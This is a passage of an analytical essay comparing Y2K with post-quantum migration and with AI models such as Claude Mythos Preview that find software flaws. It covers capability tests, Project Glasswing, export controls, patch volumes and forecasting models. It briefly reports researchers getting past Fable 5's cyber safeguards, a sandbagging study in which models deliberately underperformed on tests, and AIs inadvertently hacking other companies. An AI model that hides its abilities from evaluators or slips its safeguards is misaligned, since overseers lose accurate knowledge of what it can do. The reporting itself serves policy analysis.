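Officials can move a deadline they set. This normally gives owners a reason to wait, since a deadline that slipped once may slip again. In 2026, however, the deadline moved earlier, and owners who had planned to take until 2035 lost several years. A movable deadline also has an advantage over the Year 2000 rollover, because officials can bring it forward when the evidence becomes more worrying.

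Bringing the deadline forward has risks. Soghoian feared an upgrade on the scale of Y2K but without its years of planning and testing, which could take important systems down. The failure of an American satellite ground station at the rollover, after engineers had skipped a full test of its repair, supports his concern. Robert Joyce, a former NSA official, argued that people were reading too much into the December notices and that the migration was a strategic priority, not an emergency. On the public evidence, his view seems reasonable for most organisations, but those that use old key-establishment methods to send information that must stay secret for years have little reason to wait.

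The greater weakness of a deadline set by policy is that missing it has no visible effect. If a Y2K programme was late, computers might stop working. If an agency misses the deadline at the end of 2030, its systems will still work on 1 January 2031 as they did the day before, and the agency may never find out if an adversary later decrypts its messages. The Sheffield screening error went undiscovered for months, and a stolen copy of an encrypted file is even harder to notice.

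Owners also have no test like setting the clock forward, because they cannot run a quantum attack on their own network to see what breaks. A sceptical manager therefore cannot get the kind of demonstration Chrysler got from its assembly plant. An auditor can, however, check which algorithms a system uses. The June order requires the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to define a "cryptographic bill of materials", a standard list of the encryption inside a product, which software can check automatically. If it works, compliance may be easier to verify than in the 1990s, when one application could contain dozens of date formats.

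The Y2K effort also had deadlines set by policy, and these worked best where someone could punish or exclude those who missed them. Agencies missed the administration's target of 31 March 1999 but kept working because the rollover was still ahead. SWIFT made testing mandatory, but most of its customers were slow to start. Bank supervisors got better results with visits, ratings and formal orders, and the SEC proposed to stop unready brokers from trading.

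For encryption, the strongest tool of this kind is purchasing. From 1 January 2027, NSA requires new equipment for national security systems to support its approved algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connects this deadline with the December advisory. The June order also calls for a proposed rule, due by 19 December 2026, that would require covered federal contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030. A supplier that wants government contracts would have to comply, and its other customers would probably get the same product. The government used the same method for Y2K in 1997.

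Purchasing rules affect new equipment more easily than old, and they have little effect on firms that never sell to the government. The order also depends on funding from Congress, gives nobody a right to sue if an agency does nothing, and only asks agencies to "assist" the private owners of critical infrastructure with their plans. Encryption Consulting described NIST's draft timetable as guidance, not a binding federal standard. A bank or power company will therefore face pressure to meet the 2030 date mainly if its regulator adopts it, or if its customers and insurers start asking about it.

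## Claude Mythos Preview: a warning that came from a laboratory's tests

On 24 February 2026, staff at Anthropic began using an early version of a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, the company announced that the model was far better than its earlier ones at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. Mythos Preview already existed, unlike the quantum computer that people replacing encryption are preparing for, so the uncertainty was about how soon attackers would have something similar.

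### What Anthropic's tests measured

An attacker who knows of a vulnerability still needs an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw, for instance to crash a computer or take it over. Writing one traditionally took a skilled researcher days or weeks. Anthropic tested the model's ability to find flaws and exploit them.

The usual tests had become too easy to be of much use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Mythos Preview solved each of 35 hacking puzzles from a public set on all ten attempts. In CyberGym, a harder set, a model must reproduce a known flaw in a real program from a rough description. Mythos Preview succeeded at the first attempt on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best earlier model.

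The clearest change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was in writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already patched. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced one 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

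This result is less alarming than it sounds, because it does not mean that Mythos Preview had 181 different ways into Firefox. The formal version of the test used a stand-in for the browser that lacked several of its defences, and Anthropic found that nearly every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. After the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it used four different flaws, a large improvement over Opus 4.6, which could use only one, and not reliably.

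Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The models tried to make the programs fail, and the researchers graded the worst failure in each on a scale from one, a simple crash, to five, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level three only once, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

The researchers also had the model look for flaws that nobody had reported, since it could have recalled known ones from its training data. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious unreported flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

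Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic kept the details secret. For some flaws, it published a short code computed from the unpublished report, so people can later verify that the company had the report at the time and has not altered it. Professional reviewers paid by Anthropic examined 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. If the other reports are as good, more than a thousand of the flaws are critical. But the company sent its reviewers the most severe findings, so the 198 may not have been typical. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in describing its product as powerful, much like the consultants who sold Y2K repairs.

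Anthropic did not plan Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which Carlini and colleagues described as a by-product of general improvements in programming and reasoning. Only a month earlier, the same team had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The company's product plans would therefore have given no warning. Its staff learned what the model could do by testing it after training.

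### Withholding the model

No rule required Anthropic to act on these results. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of written commitments about dangerous models, covers risks such as biological weapons and models that act against their makers' intentions. The company judged that the risk of catastrophe in these areas was still low, and the policy was not the reason it withheld the model, according to a footnote in the system card. Managers used their own judgement, and a competitor with the same test results could have started selling its model immediately.

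Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. It expected that defending the world's software "might take years", while AI models would improve substantially within months.

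The choice of partners made sense because, as with Y2K, one large supplier's patch could protect all its customers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the beginning of June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, about 200 per partner in less than two months. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations. In October it replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

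By then, finding a flaw was quicker than confirming it, writing a patch that did not break anything else, and persuading every user to install it. In April, Carlini and colleagues explained that they were limiting the number of reports they sent so that they would not overwhelm the people who maintain the software. As a result, the list of known but unrepaired flaws kept growing.

### What outside testers found

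Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

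The simulated company was an easy target because it had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but that nobody could yet say how it would do against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both simulations.

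On 13 May, Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the institute had found GPT-5.5, a rival company's model, comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could use it. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had done slightly better on the expert puzzles, and that the institute regarded both results as part of a wider trend. If so, withholding one model could delay the danger only briefly.

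In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* to estimate how much of an advance Mythos Preview was. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

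Epoch also explained why others had found the two models equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so they could not show a real difference. The confidence intervals overlap a little, but Mythos Preview also did better on newer, harder tests.

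In early April, a manager planning a defence by extending the trend would have expected a model this good at writing exploits in about November 2026. The manager would have lost seven months of lead time in one day, even though the reasoning was sound. Y2K planners could not lose time this way because their deadline was fixed.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed each month and found that the number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise doesn't prove that the model was a breakthrough, because the partners had also just received a great deal of free computing and had started looking much harder. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run it as often. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small, freely downloadable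 models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had shown off. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models could have found those flaws themselves.

The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest that Mythos Preview was not a breakthrough. The maintainers had already checked curl with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, and most software owners have never checked their programs nearly as well.

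Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was probably in sorting them. The model can often check whether a suspected flaw is real by writing an exploit for it. People then waste less time on false alarms, which matters when they have thousands of reports to review.

### Nine weeks

On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards. Separate AI systems screened for requests about cybersecurity and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Bloomberg Government reported the release in *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Glasswing partners got the same model without those safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

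Nine weeks separated 7 April and 9 June. President Clinton signed his Y2K order in February 1998, 99 weeks before the rollover, which was already late. Bemer had published his first warning 28 years before. Nine weeks would not have been enough for a first pass at a Y2K inventory, or for the SEC's plan to move customers away from an unready broker.

Nine weeks was also shorter than Anthropic's own disclosure timetable, which gives a program's owner 90 days, and up to 45 more, before the company publishes the details of a flaw. An owner who learned of a flaw on 7 April could have kept to this timetable and still had no patch ready when Fable 5 came out.

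| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | −42 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing |
| 13 May | 36 | Schneier notes that a comparable OpenAI model is on general release |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards |
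| 12 June | 66 | The US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspends both |
| 1 July | 85 | Fable 5 returns |

The nine weeks only roughly measure lead time, which runs until harm occurs. The lead time may have been shorter, because attackers could use GPT-5.5 by mid-May at the latest. Or it may have been longer, because Fable 5 was not supposed to help attackers at all, though how much longer depends on how well its safeguards work. Before the release, Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could find a general way around them. Nobody succeeded in more than 1,000 hours of trying, although the British institute made some progress in a short test.

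On 12 June, three days after the release, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify some vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Because Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, it shut the model off for everyone (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the restriction the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

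Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some available to the public, found the same flaws, so the method had not exposed any special capability. It added a further safeguard, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the security teams it was meant for, and a first group of American organisations got it back only after two weeks. If the weaker models could do the same, the order hindered defenders more than attackers.

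### How officials and banks responded

The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve quickly met with banks, and officials in several other countries did much the same, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). By early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. An executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to share information about vulnerabilities.

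British officials warned organisations to expect a "patch wave", many security updates arriving close together. This was more useful than a general alarm because it told managers what work to prepare for. Much of the other advice was familiar. The AI Security Institute recommended installing updates regularly, controlling access to systems, and keeping good logs, all of which also protect against human attackers.

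Banks began repairing their own software, and Bank of America hired contractors to help. Like Y2K remediation, the work required extra programmers and knowledge of old systems. A bank examiner in 1999 could ask whether a bank had finished its repairs, but in 2026 nobody had a complete list of the flaws, and a bank that had patched every known flaw might face new ones within days. Most banks also depended on their suppliers for patches, and testing could not make their systems safe without them.

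Many people who worked in security thought the official response was exaggerated. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that there was "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He accepted that the model was a real technical advance but said nobody knew enough about how it would work in practice to justify the reaction. His company sells tools for finding flaws, so he may have had reasons to play down a competitor. But the limits of the British tests support his point, because an intruder in a real company has to get past active defenders.

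The officials could reasonably answer that if they waited for attackers to show what they could do with such a model, there would be no time left to prepare. Meeting the banks and telling organisations to get ready for more patches took little effort, and both would have been worthwhile even if Anthropic had overstated its results by half. The June export controls are harder to defend this way because they interrupted work that was already making software safer.

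### A year of patches

By 13 November 2026, researchers and software makers had disclosed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for all of 2025. That is about 315 a day, at least 2.3 times the 2025 rate. A company that used one in a hundred of the affected products would have had about three new flaws to consider every day.

The total is a better measure of the work facing system owners than of the threat to them. It does not mean that software had become twice as dangerous. Many of the flaws, like two-digit dates, had been there for years, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once an owner repairs it. The count also gives trivial and critical flaws equal weight, and it rises when people search harder.

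A patch endangers anyone slow to install it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, then attack machines that are still unpatched. Owners used to have some time to install a patch, because turning it into an exploit was slow, skilled work. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could do this in under a day in some cases, for less than $2,000. They advised owners to install security updates automatically where possible and to stop leaving them for routine maintenance.

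This advice conflicts with the Y2K repairers' emphasis on testing, since a repair can break a system that worked before. An untested security patch carries the same risk, but the flaw stays open while the owner tests it. Y2K managers could start early enough to test and still finish before the deadline.

Flaws came to light in October in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and in November in Java, which many banks, airlines and hospitals use to write their internal programs. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reported that an AI model had found flaws in Java and that Oracle, the company behind the language, had released a patch the same day.

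CISA urged organisations to immediately patch a Java flaw nicknamed Java4Shell, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Flaw* (2026). Under certain conditions, an attacker could use the flaw to run programs on someone else's system without logging in. Its catalogue number for the year was 114,938, which gives some idea of how many flaws were being catalogued, although organisations reserve these numbers in blocks and do not use them all.

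Silverman (2026) reported in *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* that researchers had shown the flaw worked against standard test installations of several widely used business products. A flaw in Java is worse than a flaw in a single application because thousands of applications run on Java, and their owners may not know which version each one contains. Finding out requires an inventory, so an organisation that had let its inventory lapse, as the Air Force risked doing after 2000, would first have had to make a new one.

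### The outages of November

Several large computer systems failed within a few days in mid-November, and people on social media suspected a coordinated attack. In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) counted seven outages between 12 and 17 November. The table adds details from two other newsletters, Kuo's *Patch Me If You Can* (2026) and Whittaker's *this week in security* (2026).

| Date | Owner | What happened |
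|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Users in more than 70 countries reported that their email had failed |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | The longest nationwide halt to departures since 11 September 2001 |
| 12–17 November | Workday, which supplies personnel software | Its service went down |
| 16 November | Chase | Customers had trouble reaching their accounts |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures stopped for about 90 minutes |
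| 17 November | Apple | Problems with iCloud, the App Store and other services |
| 17 November | NSA | A classified network went down for days |

Parekh reported that the owners of all seven systems denied a hack and that most blamed an upgrade or a repair that had gone wrong. If "most" is literally true, the owners attributed at least four of the failures to changes in their systems. Kuo's list of explanations includes a network upgrade, a router and a software release. The upgrade and the release are clearly changes, but a router can simply break. That gives two well-described cases and a looser claim about the others. For the NSA's network, the denial came from unnamed sources, who told NBC News that there was no sign of an attack.

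An owner may prefer to blame an outage on an upgrade, since customers forgive a mistake more easily than a break-in. But a false denial would be risky for a company as large as Microsoft or Chase, because hackers often boast and regulators ask questions. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) also reported technical causes, and no evidence of an attack on any of the seven has come out. Attackers were active that week, and Kuo mentioned that some had planted code on the websites of 178 organisations to steal customers' card details, but this did not shut the websites down.

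Parekh also concluded that AI models were finding flaws faster than people could repair them, and that the rushed repairs were now breaking things. This is plausible, and rushed or poorly tested repairs have done such damage before, most notably at the satellite ground station that failed at the Y2K rollover. But a network upgrade may not be a security patch, and even a security patch may fix a flaw that no AI model found. In the explanations Kuo listed, none of the owners mentioned a security patch or a flaw found by AI. Whittaker instead blamed decades of neglected maintenance, and asked whether outages had become more common or people were just noticing them more. Seven failures in six days is striking, but large systems fail often, and the six-day period was chosen only after the failures were known.

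The owners' change records could settle the matter by showing whether each failure followed a change, whether that change was a security patch, and how much testing it had received. Companies seldom publish such records in full, and the NSA is unlikely to publish any. Until someone does, the outages are reasonable evidence that changing large old systems is risky, which the Y2K repairers already knew, but weak evidence that the large number of flaws found by AI caused the failures.

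### Signs that the flood may ease

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, thought the numbers had already peaked. He is well placed to judge, since Linux is among the programs that AI models have searched most heavily. He might be right, because a given model can find only a limited number of flaws in old code. Once people have run the model over all of that code, only new code and harder flaws remain. The curl maintainers seem to have reached that point before Mythos Preview arrived.

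But the next model may find more flaws in a program that an earlier one has searched thoroughly, and models have been improving every few months. Linux and curl also have expert maintainers who act on reports, while a hospital's twenty-year-old booking system may have nobody to run the search and no one left who could write the patch. The flood of newly found flaws could therefore be over for the best-maintained software when it has hardly begun for the rest.

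Cisco's security research group, Talos, gave a different reason for calm, observing that people were finding flaws much faster than attackers were exploiting them. Cisco sells security products and would gain more from alarm, which makes the observation more believable. It also fits Carlini and colleagues' expectation that defenders will benefit most in the long run, as they did from earlier tools for finding flaws automatically. When those tools were new, people feared they would mainly help attackers, but programmers now routinely use them to check their work.

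The gap between discovery and exploitation may be smaller than it looks because attackers, unlike researchers, don't usually publish the flaws they know about. Attackers also need time to choose targets and get into networks, so some of the flaws disclosed in the autumn may not cause trouble until 2027. Defenders can use that delay to install patches, but nobody knows how long it will be.

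## What changes when the date is unknown and tests give the warning

Three days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the technology writer Anil Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, compared the work ahead with the repairs of the 1990s. He wrote that every organisation would again have to update its systems at once, but this time nobody knew which systems had the fault or "what date the new millennium starts". Other writers have made the same comparison, some to urge preparation and others to argue that people are exaggerating the danger. Their conclusions depend partly on what they think happened in 2000.

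### What the writers believe about Y2K

Dash believed the Y2K fault was dangerous and that experts around the world repaired it in time. He saw some hope in cooperation between technology companies, but he expected little from the American government and thought it was luck that the company with the strongest model was a fairly careful one. He also called Y2K an unexpected requirement, which is wrong because Bemer had published a warning 28 years earlier. The mistake matters because people who ignored the two-digit year had decades to change their minds.

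Jonathan Blessing was the BBC's Y2K coordinator for the Americas and spent months preparing systems for a single night. In *Every Day is Y2K*, he writes that models like Mythos present "a condition" instead of a date, because each new model will find more flaws and the repairs will never end. He regards Y2K as a real problem that people solved, but he gives the deadline much of the credit. If he is right, an organisation that copies the inventories and tests of the 1990s will still lack the deadline that made people finish them.

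The historian Zachary Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, agrees that people met the challenge of Y2K but draws a different lesson. Two-digit years spread partly through official standards, including a federal one that gave a whole date six digits. Bemer's 1971 warning was a comment on those standards. Loeb suggests looking for similar choices that people are making now to save money, as power, finance and telecommunications come to depend on AI, and asking which could cause trouble in thirty years. He worries about AI systems that fail, whereas Dash and Blessing worry about ones that work well for attackers.

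Critics of the alarm about AI tend to remember Y2K as a scare. Kenneth Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, gave more moderate advice than his title suggests. He wanted the country to modernise, "but safely". David Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, went much further. He grouped Y2K with other crises that he thinks served elites more than the public, and suggested that somebody had planned the AI panic of September 2026, though he admitted there was no direct proof. In a second article the same day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, he accepted that AI brings real dangers, including cyberattacks. He is therefore closer to Dash on cyberattacks, the AI hazard that most resembles Y2K, than the title of his first article implies.

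Egberto Willies (2026) took a middle position in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*. He accepted that the date fault was real but argued that fear had created a spending frenzy, and that corporations were now profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way. His account fits the evidence on Y2K better than Strom's, because the repairs to critical systems were worth making but the last part of the spending is hard to defend.

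People who have a low opinion of the Y2K effort can still take the danger from AI seriously. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, the columnist Peggy Noonan assumed that Y2K had been a false alarm, yet urged people to concentrate on AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". The quiet New Year of 2000 therefore cannot settle the argument for either side, and comparing the hazards themselves is more useful.

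### Comparing the hazards

*Corporate America's AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s* (James Pethokoukis, 2026) describes companies beginning to copy the Y2K effort in October 2026. How much they can usefully copy depends on what AI hazards have in common with the Y2K bug.

| Feature | Y2K | Quantum computers and encryption | AI models that find software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 January 2000, or earlier for programs that looked ahead | Experts disagree by many years; governments set deadlines, mostly from 2030 to 2035 | Unknown; one model arrived about seven months ahead of the trend |
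| Mechanism | One fault in many forms | A known attack on known algorithms, and possibly others | Many unrelated flaws, mostly unknown until somebody finds them |
| Known repair | Yes | Yes, if the new algorithms prove secure | Usually, for each flaw once somebody has found it |
| Adversary | None | Spies who store data now | Attackers who can choose the weakest system |
| Owner's incentive | The owner's own computers might stop on a date everyone knew | Weak, because missing a deadline has no visible effect | Mixed, because a break-in hurts the owner but also customers |
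| End of the task | Soon after the rollover, except for windows that expired later | When the old algorithms are gone, unless the new ones fail | None in sight while models keep improving |

The repairers knew from the date when to stop. They also used it to rank systems by when each would first fail, to set deadlines ahead of it and to limit emergency staffing to a few nights. Owners without a date can still rank their systems by importance, but they can't keep a whole staff on alert for years.

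The difference in mechanism is smaller than Dash's comparison implies. Owners in the 1990s also had to make an inventory to find out which of their systems stored two-digit years, and Loeb points out that it was nearly impossible to predict whether a faulty system would carry on, corrupt its data or stop. But programmers then knew to search for date fields, whereas someone who runs an AI model over a payroll program is looking for any mistake an attacker could use.

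Whether a **repair** is known depends on the AI hazard. Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, objected that the alignment problem, how to make AI models act as people intend, "doesn't have a COBOL patch". This is a good reason not to expect a Y2K-style programme to solve alignment, but a poor objection to using one for software flaws, which programmers have been repairing for decades. Bryan also observed that nobody wanted two-digit dates to break banking software, while millions of people are trying to make AI more powerful. The Y2K fault therefore stayed the same while programmers repaired it, but people who defend software against AI have to keep up with better models every few months.

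Several of the best Y2K methods work less well against an adversary. A date fault in an unimportant computer usually stayed unimportant, so owners could leave it until it failed. An attacker can enter through the same computer and move on to an important one, which makes fix on failure and triage by importance riskier. Sharing information is also more dangerous, because a published flaw, or even the patch for it, can show an attacker where to strike. When Congress encouraged firms in 1998 to publish what they knew about faulty products, nobody could use the information to make the date faults occur sooner. AI can also cause harm without an attacker. IANS's *Global firms race to defend against AI with 'tsunami of patching'* (2026) reported that AI from companies including Google and Anthropic had inadvertently hacked into other companies that year.

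Owners needed outside pressure even when they knew the date. Lecture slides by Thomas (2017) cite a 1995 British government survey in which only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem and 8% of companies had assessed their risk. By 1997 most audit firms required their clients to be Y2K compliant. Auditors could require this because compliance had a fairly clear meaning, but they cannot certify that a program is free of flaws that next year's AI model will find.

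Banks also resent paying for protection against a danger that AI companies helped to create. PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) quotes Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, who compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". His complaint has some force, though Anthropic offered his bank and other partners free use of Mythos Preview. It has a precedent in Y2K, when owners paid suppliers to correct or replace faulty programs the same suppliers had sold them.

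Blessing is probably too certain that the task will never end. Linus Torvalds thinks the number of newly found flaws in well-maintained software has already peaked. Owners can also retire old programs. The Y2K work did not end completely either, since some repairs used date windows that expired twenty years later. But a Y2K manager could send the contractors home in January 2000, while a manager who does the same after a large round of patching may need them again when the next AI model appears.

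### A race against an unknown date

A simple model shows what the lack of a date does to a plan. Suppose that harm is equally likely to arrive in any month, provided it has not arrived already, and that the mean wait is 24 months. If a defence takes *L* months, the chance that defenders finish before the harm arrives is

P = e^(−L/24)

P is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, for a 12-month defence and e^(−1.5), or about 22%, for a 36-month defence. The table compares this constant risk with a risk that starts at zero and rises steadily, also with a mean wait of 24 months, and with a hazard known to be 24 months away. For the rising risk, P = e^(−(π/4)(L/24)²).

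| Time the defence needs | Constant risk | Rising risk | Known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% | 95% | Finished 18 months early |
| 12 months | 61% | 82% | Finished 12 months early |
| 24 months | 37% | 46% | Finished with no margin |
| 36 months | 22% | 17% | 12 months late |

With a known date, an owner can say at the start whether a plan will finish in time, if the work takes as long as expected. Without one, the owner can't tell, because the hazard may arrive before even a short defence is ready or late enough for a long one to be finished. Under a constant risk, a plan that aims to finish by the mean arrival time fails 63% of the time, because half of all arrivals come within 17 months and a few very long waits pull the mean up.

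Delay also has a different effect when the date is unknown. An owner with 24 months until a known date can wait six months before starting a 12-month defence and still finish six months early. Under a constant risk, the same delay lowers the chance of success from 61% to 47%. Waiting for cheaper tools was sometimes sensible before 2000, but it is a gamble for an owner who cannot know how much time they can spare.

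If the risk is constant, the mean wait after a quiet year is still 24 months. This weakens Bryan's complaint that AI risk is always "five years away", because a forecaster could repeat the same estimate every year and be right each time. But nobody knows the rate. Someone who considers mean waits of 12 and 48 months equally likely should, after a quiet year, favour the longer one by about two to one. A quiet year is therefore some reason for calm, but a much weaker one than the passing of 1 January 2000.

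Some of the model's other assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that the owner starts immediately and knows how long the work will take, which Y2K owners seldom knew before they had an inventory. It also assumes that attackers ignore the defence, although real attackers might hurry if they saw their opportunity closing. While AI models are improving, the rising risk may be more realistic than the constant one. That would help owners whose defences take little time to build, because they could use the early months when the danger is still low.

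The least realistic assumption is that an unfinished defence gives no protection. Suppose a 36-month programme repairs the systems that account for half of the expected damage in its first 12 months. The chance of finishing the whole programme in time is still 22%, but the chance of finishing those systems in time is 61%. An owner without a date should therefore start with the work that prevents the most harm per month, and put each repair into service as soon as it is safe to do so. Y2K programmes could leave more of the benefit until the end, as long as they finished before the rollover.

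### What a capability test can show

When Chrysler set the clocks forward at its Michigan plant, it learned which of its machines would fail and on what date. An owner cannot learn that much from a dangerous-capability evaluation, because harm from an AI model also requires someone to get hold of the model, want to use it, choose a target and find the target's defences weak. As an invented example, suppose a test raises the chance that a model has a dangerous ability from 10% to 90%, and the chance of all the other steps happening within a year is 5%. The risk of harm that year rises from 0.5% to 4.5%. A test can therefore be very informative about a model and still leave most of the uncertainty about harm unresolved.

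An owner can get closer to a Y2K test by running a model on their own software. If the model finds a flaw and proves it with a working exploit, the owner knows what to repair. A clean result is less reassuring than one from a clock test. The date arithmetic that Chrysler tested in 1997 was going to be the same in 2000, but a better model may find a flaw next month that this one missed.

Tests of biological knowledge are further from any particular harm, and in 2025 two companies had to decide what to do when such tests were inconclusive. On 22 May, Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3. They included stronger security against theft of the model, and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, but it could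 no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

In one of Anthropic's tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People who used Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those by people who had only the internet. On 17 July, OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards it had prepared for a model that could.

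Both companies in effect reversed the burden of proof, since they now acted when they were uncertain whether a danger existed. This is hard on a company because it is difficult to prove that a danger is absent. Faults in embedded chips were hard to rule out before 2000 for the same reason.

Later evidence suggests that the 2025 tests may have overstated how much that year's models helped beginners, because a good written plan evidently did not make someone good at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly gave 153 novices either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference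 that could easily be due to chance.

But the trial did not prove that the models were harmless. Novices with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial provides little evidence about experts or later models. By the time its results came out in February 2026, the companies had released newer models. A thorough test of real harm can take longer than the lead time it is supposed to provide, so companies have to base their decisions on quicker, less realistic tests.

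Tests can give false alarms, and they can also miss an ability that a model has. Testers may use the wrong instructions, give the model too little time, or leave out tools that an attacker would supply. For example, a report that Mythos Preview "cannot" complete the British simulation of an attack on industrial equipment would soon have been out of date.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues instructed leading models to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping their scores on harmless tests. A low score can therefore be misleading, but the experiment did not measure how often a model would hide an ability without being told to. Y2K testers also missed faults, but a payroll program could not recognise a test and behave differently during it.

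### Dating a capability from a trend

Forecasters can try to estimate a rough date by extending a trend in test results. The best-known example is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in 2025 by the research organisation METR. Kwa, West and colleagues measured the length of a range of software tasks by timing skilled people on them, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeded half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and recent models seemed to be improving faster.

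Small differences in the doubling time produce very different dates. The best model in early 2025 could handle tasks of about an hour. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings more. Models would reach that length in mid-2029 if the doubling time were seven months, and in late summer 2027 if it were four. A three-year programme begun in early 2025 would finish before the first date but after the second.

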